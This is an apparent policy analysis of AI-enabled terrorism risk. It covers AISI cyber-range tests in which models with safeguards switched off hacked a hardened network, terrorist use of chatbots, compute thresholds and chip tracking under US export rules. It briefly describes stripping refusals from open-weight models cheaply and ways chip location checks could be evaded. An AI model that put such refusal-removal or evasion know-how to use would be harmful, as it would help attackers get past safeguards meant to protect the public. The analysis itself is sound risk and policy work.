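AISI spent five months building a cyber range to test AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which almost any terrorist group could afford.

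However, the conditions favoured the attacker, as Zorz explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated security software ran on the network, but no person or AI system responded to incidents. One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons. AISI had also set up a router incorrectly, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

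AISI did not measure uplift in the strict sense, which is how much either model would help a human attacker. A state that employs skilled hackers might save only time and money, while a group with no hackers would gain a capability it lacked.

The missing defenders matter, but some real organisations hardly have any. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recently had the same team of friendly hackers attack a water company and a government services body at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes the exercise. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches for intruders.) Staff at one organisation spotted the first malicious file and took affected machines offline within 2 to 20 minutes. Nobody at the other organisation responded. The hackers gained control of the main Windows network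 at both.

Tests on real software and hardware products show clearer limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the most difficult category, "Elite". OpenAI nonetheless gives GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" cyber rating, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy result supports that rating. According to OpenAI, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" threshold is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.

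Breaking into an office network is also not enough to cause a blackout. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, an AISI cyber range that focuses on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The Decoder reported that a newer version later completed both Cooling Tower and The Last Ones. Real plants are messier than simulations, but a lack of specialist knowledge now looks like a much weaker barrier to attacking a plant.

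These abilities are growing quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Tests with the safeguards off matter more as open-weight models catch up. AISI found that these models trailed closed models on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025.

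### What attackers have done with AI so far

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use the internet, tracks plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it had listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths.

The tracker is good evidence that attackers use AI, but it can't show how many of the people killed would be alive if the attackers hadn't had it. Many attackers might have found the same information with a search engine. As AI becomes an ordinary way to look things up, more attackers will use it whether or not it makes a difference. The tracker's total could also be too low, since investigators may never see an attacker's conversations with a model, and prosecutions come months or years after the attacks.

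The case of Jaswant Singh Chail shows how hard it is to assign a cause. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Chail at Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a crossbow. He had talked with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. Using a crossbow requires no help from AI, so any contribution from the chatbot was probably encouragement. The encouragement may have mattered a great deal to him, but chip controls and virology safeguards would not have prevented it. To learn more from such cases, investigators would have to record what the attacker asked, whether the answer was correct and whether it was available elsewhere.

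### Whether AI favours the attacker

Even if AI helps terrorists, it might help their targets more. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a technology should spread widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI's uses in biological weapons and in attacks on critical infrastructure in the second category.

*Superintelligence Strategy* points out that biology favors attackers, because a pathogen copies itself while scientists are still working on a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. Covid-19 supports this point. Companies developed vaccines faster than ever before, yet the first large vaccination campaigns began about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, when more than a million people had died. But attackers gain this advantage only after someone has released a working pathogen, so it makes a successful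 attack far more harmful but no easier to carry out.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument about infrastructure on "patch lag", the delay between the discovery of a software flaw and its repair. A power station may be unable to stop for an update, or may depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome web browser, is more resilient, but add that a defender has to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one that was overlooked.

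That last point applies to breaking in, but an intruder must also avoid notice at every later stage, so defenders have several chances to detect the attack. Defenders can also use AI. In *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the British government describes trials of leading models in its own cyber defence. But AI that finds flaws is less useful to a water company that cannot install the fixes, so the argument about patch lag still holds.

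Attackers therefore have an advantage over infrastructure operators partly because they can act sooner. A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, while a utility may need years to replace old equipment. Giving defenders a model some months before everyone else would narrow the gap without permanently withholding the model from the public.

### Efficiency or transformation

Many terrorism researchers expect AI to make existing activities such as propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but see little evidence that it will transform what terrorists can do. Terrorists have usually preferred methods that are cheap, reliable and easy to obtain. Attackers were using knives and vehicles while politicians warned of weapons of mass destruction and devastating cyberattacks. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological weapons around the turn of the century but never demonstrated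 a serious ability to use them. As of mid-2026, researchers could not confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly forecasts that the effect of AI will probably be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

These sceptics also worry about the harm exaggeration can do. Money and attention spent on a hypothetical AI-designed pathogen cannot be used to stop the next van attack. Fear of terrorists getting unconventional weapons has led to bad decisions before, and it was a large part of the public case for invading Iraq in 2003.

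The head of Tech Against Terrorism accepts nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning about what terrorists prefer, but draws the opposite conclusion. An open-weight model with its refusals removed, running on a private computer, is cheap, adaptable, simple to use and hard to detect. If terrorists look for those qualities, they should find such a model very attractive.

This is a good reply where the model is concerned, but a weapon can be hard to build even when advice is easy to get. A pathogen would still take a laboratory and months of skilled work, and most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' study could not complete even the practice tasks. A terrorist who prefers simple methods will probably ask for help with a simple attack. That help would make ordinary terrorism somewhat more efficient, much as the sceptics expect.

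Cyberattacks are harder for sceptics to dismiss, because a model can carry out the attack as well as advise on it. Terrorists may have avoided destructive hacking because it was difficult, and a model that can break into a hardened network for $168 removes much of that difficulty. A record that ends in mid-2026 offers little guidance on how terrorists would use such a model.

How much AI adds also depends on which attacks a government is trying to prevent. Broekaert and Clarke, who study the Islamic State's use of AI, find that AI makes worst-case scenarios more severe but adds only moderately to the severity of more likely ones, such as propaganda and operational planning. The nonproliferation plan is mainly meant to prevent the worst cases. Groups like Aum are so rare that the behavior of ordinary terrorists is a poor guide to what the next such group would attempt. Even modest help from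 AI could matter more to a cult with its own chemists than extensive help would to someone planning a knife attack.

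## How far AI chips resemble fissile material

To keep AI chips from rogue actors, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Enriched uranium and plutonium are the main fissile materials, which can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a nuclear weapon.

Like fissile material, chips are physical, so officials can count them and stop them at a border, which they can't do with an algorithm. Chips are also extremely hard to make, as enriched uranium is, so only a few companies produce the kind that leading models need, and supply is limited. Hendrycks and colleagues add that compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. If they are right, a rogue actor with few chips will have only weak AI.

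AI chips, like fissile material, are clearly physical and hard to make. The link between how many chips an actor has and how capable its AI can be is more doubtful, and much of the value of counting chips depends on that link.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It calls these checks "safeguards", a word that means something different when applied to AI models. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

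Most of the work is bookkeeping. A plant's operator records every movement of nuclear material, and inspectors compare the books with what they find. They weigh containers, take samples, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. For each area of a plant they calculate:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

An area that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 60 kg should hold 80 kg. If inspectors find 79.5 kg, either someone has taken half a kilogram or the measurements are slightly off. In a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg.

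Inspectors judge how much missing material matters by the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), it is 25 kg of uranium-235. The 80 kg error in the example would equal ten significant quantities of plutonium.

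Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that a significant quantity allows for losses in manufacturing, so it is not the minimum needed for a bomb. It also differs from a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting the IAEA's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

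Cost is one reason the IAEA has not lowered the significant quantity. This figure helps determine how often inspectors must visit, since they aim to catch a diversion before anyone could turn the material into a weapon. Moore estimates that halving the figure for plutonium would require the agency, which is already short of funds, to inspect about twice as often.

Nuclear accounting also works much better for declared material than for hidden material. In 2024, 137 of the states with full safeguards agreements had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. A register of AI chips would probably also work much better for declared chips than for hidden ones.

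### Comparing the two

| Property | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in circulation | Well over a thousand tonnes, mostly held by nuclear-armed states | Millions of chips, with new ones constantly on sale |
| Civilian use | Reactors, research and medical isotopes, with few licensed buyers | Almost any industry |
| Detectability | Radiation, though shielding can hide it | No distinctive emissions from a chip; large datacentres have visible buildings and heavy power use |
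| Lifespan | Thousands of years or more | Several years of heavy use |
| Substitutes | Very few | Older or weaker chips, in larger numbers |
| Remote rental | Impossible | Routine |
| Minimum dangerous amount | Physics sets a floor, though experts dispute the safety margin | No fixed amount |

Chips are easier to control than fissile material in some respects. They are separate items with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them without measurement error. They also wear out, so a pariah state would have to keep smuggling in replacements, whereas plutonium from the 1950s is still usable in a weapon. Chip designers can also add features that report a chip's location, which nobody can do with uranium.

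The ageing of chips helps nonproliferation less than it seems to, however, because a working chip performs as many operations as it did when new, even after it falls behind the newest ones. If programmers find more efficient ways to train and run models, the same chip can do more.

Civilian demand is a bigger problem. Very few organisations have a reason to buy highly enriched uranium, so an unfamiliar customer attracts attention. An order for AI chips could come from a hospital, a bank or a film studio, and most such orders are innocent, so a front company is harder to spot.

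Unlike fissile material, AI chips can be rented and used over the internet from another country. Every chip could be in its registered location while a terrorist group runs a model on some of them. To prevent this, the cloud provider would have to know who its customers are and perhaps what they are doing, which it can't learn by counting chips.

The last row of the table weakens the comparison most. A group with half the chips it needs can often train the same model by running them for twice as long, whereas a group with half the plutonium it needs can't make up the difference by waiting. A limit on chip numbers therefore only slows training, unless the limit is so low that training would take years or the model wouldn't fit in the chips' memory.

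### How closely compute tracks capability

Hendrycks and colleagues call compute the dominant factor in AI performance. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests. They also say that scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model improves with more compute, have held across fifteen orders of magnitude.

A correlation over such a wide range can be real but still be of little use for comparing models of similar size. Body weight predicts strength well across animals from mice to elephants, but it is a poor predictor of which of two wrestlers will win. Algorithms also improved while developers were buying more compute, so a simple correlation overstates the effect of compute by including some of the gains from better algorithms.

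Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to separate the two. Most tests soon become too easy for new models, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. Ho and colleagues therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. Their formula is:

*score = σ(α(C − D))*

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The formula does not include compute or release dates, so it doesn't assume the relationship that Hendrycks and colleagues want to establish.

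On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues combined the scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from better software. They found that each year developers needed about a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research group where three of the five researchers work.

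Some individual scores also fit poorly with the idea that compute matters most. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest chat model when it came out in February 2025, scored 2.09 on the scale, below the much smaller o3-mini at 2.29. OpenAI had trained o3-mini to reason through problems at length, which mattered more on these tests than size. A single capability score cannot reflect all of a model's strengths, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that different models suit different tasks.

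In the more recent *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of how well its models predicted text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and argues that training compute has become a poor indicator of what a model can do.

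Kaplan thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Developers use huge amounts of it on experiments and on generating training data, in addition to the final training run. But he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run.

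If researchers need chips to discover better algorithms, then some of the progress credited to algorithms comes indirectly from compute, which partly restores the claim that compute dominates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this effect in its forecasts by modelling how investment in compute leads to better algorithms. On that view, a country cut off from chips would fall behind in algorithms as well as compute.

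The defence works well for a state that wants to lead the world in AI, but badly for a rogue actor, who can copy a method that somebody else spent heavily to discover. Companies keep many methods secret, which should delay copying. But a terrorist group only needs a model good enough for an attack, and the compute required to reach any given level of capability keeps falling.

### What happens to a limit on training

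A threshold for training compute is AI's closest equivalent to a significant quantity. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes proposals under which developers would have to report training runs above such a threshold, and governments would monitor those runs and perhaps ban them.

Consider a training run of 10^26 operations that lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Suppose that each chip delivers 4×10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of the advertised speed of an Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The number of chips needed is:

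*10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 7.8×10^6) ≈ 32,000*

If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the same result requires one-sixth as many chips a year later. The electricity figures below assume that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for 90 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
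| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellite images can easily reveal undeclared datacentres. A site with 32,000 chips would be hard to hide, but 150 chips would fit in an ordinary building and use about as much power as a large supermarket. Under the same assumptions, a group willing to take a year could do the job with 37 chips.

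The example assumes that progress continues at the same rate for three years and that the group can learn the new methods. It also assumes that the group has enough data and skilled engineers, links its chips efficiently and succeeds on its first training run. A real project would need extra compute for experiments and failed runs. But the example also assumes that the chips stay the same, and newer ones would further reduce the number needed.

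The rate of improvement is uncertain. If efficiency improved only threefold each year, as an older estimate suggested, the group would still need about 1,200 chips after three years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates an annual improvement of 16 to 60 times for developers trying to match an existing level of capability. A rogue actor's position is closer to theirs than to that of developers at the frontier. At 16 times a year, the group would need about eight chips after three years. At 60 times, the calculation gives about a seventh of one chip, which is a good reason not to extrapolate that rate over three years.

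One reader of MIRI's post objected that a few inefficient models drive the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used enormous amounts of compute for what they could do, so later models could easily match them with much less. Leaving out these two models would probably bring the estimate close to earlier estimates. Sixfold therefore seems a sensible, though imprecise, middle figure.

Even sixfold may be too fast for small clusters. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, has a greater advantage over its predecessor in larger models. If other improvements also help larger models more, estimates based on huge training runs will overstate how much a group with 150 chips would gain. This makes the last row of the table the least reliable.

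Legislators still have to choose a threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to help decide which developers their frontier AI rules cover, 机器之心 reports. Since June 2026 Anthropic has argued for 10^25. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, that tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress. The IAEA, by contrast, still uses the significant quantities for uranium that it published in 1980. Governments would have to lower a compute threshold regularly to keep covering the same capabilities, and each cut would give them more companies to monitor.

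*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposals to base international agreements on monitoring compute, because dangerous training might soon be possible on unmonitored chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models could exclude the strongest ones. If one of those had taken 3×10^26 operations to train and newer methods were three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations.

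Nesov is right that a threshold can still catch attempts to match the strongest models, at least for now. That helps more against a pariah state that wants to rival the leading companies than against a group that only needs a model good enough to help with one attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say AI development will need less compute in the "far future", but the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability is already falling.

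### Running a finished model

All these calculations concern training, which a group can skip if it already has somebody else's weights. Suppose that a model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that the file stores each in 4 bits. Since a byte is 8 bits, the whole file takes up:

*2.8×10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4×10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes*

A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold about one-eighteenth of that, so the group needs at least 18 chips. In practice it would want more, because the chips also need memory for the conversation in progress. Suppliers commonly sell the chips in servers of eight, so a realistic purchase would be three servers, with 24 chips in total. The 90-day training run in the earlier example needed more than 1,300 times as many.

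Many useful models are smaller. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, has one trillion parameters, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US Military Academy. At 4 bits each, its weights would fit on seven 80-gigabyte chips, so a single server could run it. Someone willing to wait longer for answers could use even fewer AI chips by keeping part of the model in ordinary computer memory.

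Retraining a copy of a model to remove its refusals can take very little hardware. CTC Sentinel describes a method that cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1 per cent using one graphics card and less than $200. Larger models are harder to retrain.

The biggest difference between chips and fissile material is that chips don't become part of the weapon. Enriched uranium goes into the bomb, so a government that keeps control of the uranium also prevents anyone from using it in a weapon. The chips that train a model stay in the datacentre when somebody copies the weights, which makes them more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Seizing every centrifuge would not recover uranium that a smuggler had already taken, and seizing the training chips would not recover a copied model. Stolen weights are worse than stolen uranium in one respect, because a thief can make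 more copies of them.

Controls on chips could still limit what a group does with a model it has obtained. Three servers can answer questions for a dozen people, but they can't run thousands of copies of the model for a hacking campaign or automate AI research on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Smaller attacks need much less computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's Zero Energy range cheaply, and a group planning a biological attack might need only a few conversations with a model. A government trying to stop those uses by controlling hardware would have to track purchases of two or three servers and rentals of a few hours, which ordinary businesses also make.

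## Export controls and chip tracking

Hendrycks and colleagues want officials to know where every advanced AI chip is, from its first sale until its disposal. Officials would rely mainly on licences and inspectors, with features inside the chips as a backup.

A company selling such chips would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any transfer the buyer plans to make. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, could issue these licences. Sellers with a good record might not need a licence if they reported every resale or move.

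Inspectors would then visit datacentres to check the records against the chips there. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras would show whether the declared chips were still in place. If an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, someone would have to verify its disposal, because the owner could otherwise report a working chip as scrap and sell it.

Random checks can work well against large diversions but are less effective against small ones. Suppose a datacentre has declared 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and its owner has secretly sold 60 of them. An inspector who looks for 60 servers chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has sold only three servers, enough for a small group to run a very large model, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. The inspector would have to look for roughly 790 servers to raise it to 95 per cent.

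Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using firmware, the built-in software closest to the hardware, to help control chips. A chip could report its location, shut down in the wrong country, stop working unless an authority regularly renews its permission, or connect only to chips on an approved list. They think a firmware update could adapt the security features that Nvidia's H100 already has for corporate customers, without a physical redesign. They expect these measures to reduce the number of smuggled chips that still work, but not to provide perfect security.

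### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification relies on the fact that a signal takes time to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and works out the farthest away the chip could be:

*maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

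Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after contacting it, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance, and the key prevents another machine from answering in the chip's place. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but making it seem closer is much harder. Routing the signal through a computer near the server doesn't help, because the signal still has to reach the chip and return. A private radio link could help the owner a little, since radio waves travel through air at almost 300,000 km a second. A cautious verifier would assume that speed, which raises the limit in the example to 1,500 km.

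Using several servers can narrow down a chip's location. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from a server in Singapore, replies to that server in 6 milliseconds. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 600 km of Singapore, an area that includes much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia. A server in Bangkok gets a reply in 16 milliseconds, so the chip is also within 1,600 km of Bangkok, which rules out the southern part of the first circle. The first measurement alone shows that nobody has smuggled the chip to southern China, which is at least 1,900 km from Singapore, even though the two measurements together don't give the chip's exact location.

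Every millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the limit. Delays occur because cables rarely run straight, and routers and the chip take time to respond. If congestion delayed the Singapore reply to 25 milliseconds, the limit would be 2,500 km, and the test could no longer rule out China. Repeating the test and keeping the shortest time addresses this, since delays can only make a chip look farther away.

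Hendrycks and colleagues put the method's precision at "tens to hundreds of kilometers" and consider this enough to tell whether a chip is in the right country. Whether it is enough depends on the country. Parts of North Korea are within 50 km of central Seoul, so a server in Seoul would need a reply from the chip in well under half a millisecond to rule out North Korea. In practice, the server would have to be in or very near the datacentre it was checking.

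Even a precise location measurement can't show who is using a chip or what they are doing with it. The measurement also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because someone who extracted the key could use a laptop beside the server to respond in place of a chip on another continent.

### Permission that expires

A chip that doesn't respond may be in North Korea, but it may also be broken, in storage or offline. Periodic authorisation deals with this by making a chip stop working if it doesn't respond for too long. Each chip needs a valid digital permit to work, and an authority renews the permit only after confirming that nobody has tampered with the chip or moved it without permission. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to disabling a lost or stolen iPhone.

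With a 30-day permit, a thief could use a stolen chip for up to 30 days, which is too short for a 90-day training run but long enough to ask a model about a pathogen. A one-day permit would leave a thief much less time, but a weekend network failure could then shut down a hospital's computers. Whoever issued the permits could also cut off customers during a trade dispute, and a hacker who took over the system could cut them off too.

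Foreign buyers would notice that risk. Citing security concerns, China has already directed its companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just below earlier American limits. Khawam thinks Beijing more likely wanted to protect its own chipmakers and press for better American chips (*Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, 2026). An American off switch would make China's security argument much more convincing.

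Restricting which chips can connect to one another has fewer side effects, but it mainly stops people from building large clusters. That would hinder a pariah state trying to train its own model, but not a group running a copied model on three servers.

Firmware controls also take time to spread, because an owner who plans to evade them has no reason to update chips already in use. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the controls to cover more chips as new generations replace old ones.

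### American rules in December 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In 2023 it extended licensing to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for exports to most of the world, fairly close to what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

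North Korea and Iran were already under much broader embargoes, so their main way to get American AI chips is through a buyer in another country. A stricter ban on direct sales would therefore change little.

US policy has moved towards controlled chip sales to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, two powerful chips a generation behind the newest. It now reviews each application on its merits, under conditions that Khawam describes.

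One condition caps shipments of each chip to China at half of its sales in the United States, so if Nvidia sold a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Khawam reports that the cap would let China acquire the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice as many as Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

The exporter must also certify that its Chinese buyers carry out know-your-customer checks, which verify who will use the chips, to keep the Chinese military from getting access. The US Treasury collects a 25 per cent tariff. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the sales by arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to develop its own.

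Critics doubt that anybody can enforce these conditions. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations went further and argued for banning all AI chip exports to China. A buyer could also redirect chips to rogue actors. Three servers hold 24 chips, about one in 37,500 of those the cap would allow, and American inspectors are poorly placed to notice such a small loss inside China.

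The US government was still allowing H200 sales case by case in early December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The administration seemed content with that policy. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were necessary (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

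### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, is the closest Congress has come to the proposed tracking system. It would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to detect diversion, which is the movement of legally sold goods to a buyer or country not authorised to have them.

The bill's central requirement has become looser. In August 2025 Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered an amendment that called for a mechanism "that permits location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). By March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, the mechanism only had to show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. Inspections could satisfy that requirement, even for chips that cannot report their location.

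Huizenga offered another version for the annual defence bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists several acceptable methods and lets the Commerce Secretary vary them by region and company. Exporters could rely on periodic inspections, signals to a trusted server, or a reliable company's statement that it still has all its chips. The amendment omits or makes optional much of what Hendrycks and colleagues asked for.

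| Measure in the 2025 proposal | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|
| Record of each chip, its owner and every resale | The Commerce Secretary may keep a record of exported chips and their current users |
| On-site checks | One of several acceptable methods |
| Location reports from the chip | One of several acceptable methods |
| Tamper-evident cameras | Not named |
| Verified disposal | An American company that keeps control of its chips can vouch for their disposal |
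| Shutdown in the wrong country | No requirement |
| Periodic authorisation | Not named |

The amendment states that it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, automatic limits on where a chip works, or location features that need physical changes to the hardware. The Secretary could waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

The chip industry objected even to the looser version. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking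 Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account is second-hand. But in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across datacentres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Basic location reporting is therefore probably feasible. The tool doesn't show that the reports would be reliable if the chips' owner were trying to deceive Nvidia, since a smuggler would have a reason to tamper with it.

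The association's objection is stronger against a requirement for tamper-proof signals than against the bill as it stood in June. The June text allows a company that can't make the signals work to arrange inspections instead, if the Secretary accepts them. It also limits the first set of requirements to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires too little. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's wording supports the main complaints. Inspections are optional, and the text calls them "periodic" without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An operator with a week's warning could move smuggled chips elsewhere or borrow servers to replace those it had sold. Rehman also argues that the record of chips and users should be compulsory, since it would help with enforcement now and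 could help verify a treaty later.

The deadlines are also longer. The May 2025 version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require basic security mechanisms, and the March 2026 version gives it a year. The Department would have two years to assess possible improvements and up to two more to require them, but it could decide not to. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, basic tracking might not start until the end of 2027 and stronger tracking until the end of 2030, though the Department could act sooner.

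The June text also loosens a requirement that Rehman doesn't discuss. The March text required the final rule to include a duty to report chips that fail their checks, but the June text says that the rule "may" include one. Without that duty, an exporter could learn that 500 chips had stopped responding and not report it.

In July the Senate's negotiators planned to add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to their version of the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over chip sales to countries such as China, and the MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support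 for the chip measures on 3 December. Faisal reports that his was the last approval the negotiators needed.

House Republicans then published the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December. It would limit total shipments of the relevant chips to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States, according to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). It would also require the Commerce Department to refuse all licences to sell the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. RIA Novosti's short summary doesn't mention chip tracking. The negotiators' agreement suggests that the bill includes the Chip Security Act, but it doesn't establish the wording, and much of the Act's value depends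 on which optional provisions ("may") have become mandatory ("shall").

### Rules for China, a case about terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for compute security mainly as protection against rogue actors, but Congress has written its rules mainly with China in mind. The June amendment requires a yearly report on how the Chinese military's Rocket Force uses AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, blurred the two purposes when he compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". A government could reasonably worry about both threats, but a measure that reduces one may do little about the other.

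The June amendment covers chips that reach a "destination of concern", which means a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea, or another country that the Commerce Secretary adds. If a terrorist group bought three servers containing 24 chips in Germany and ran them there, the chips wouldn't have gone to a destination of concern, and even a perfect location check wouldn't flag them.

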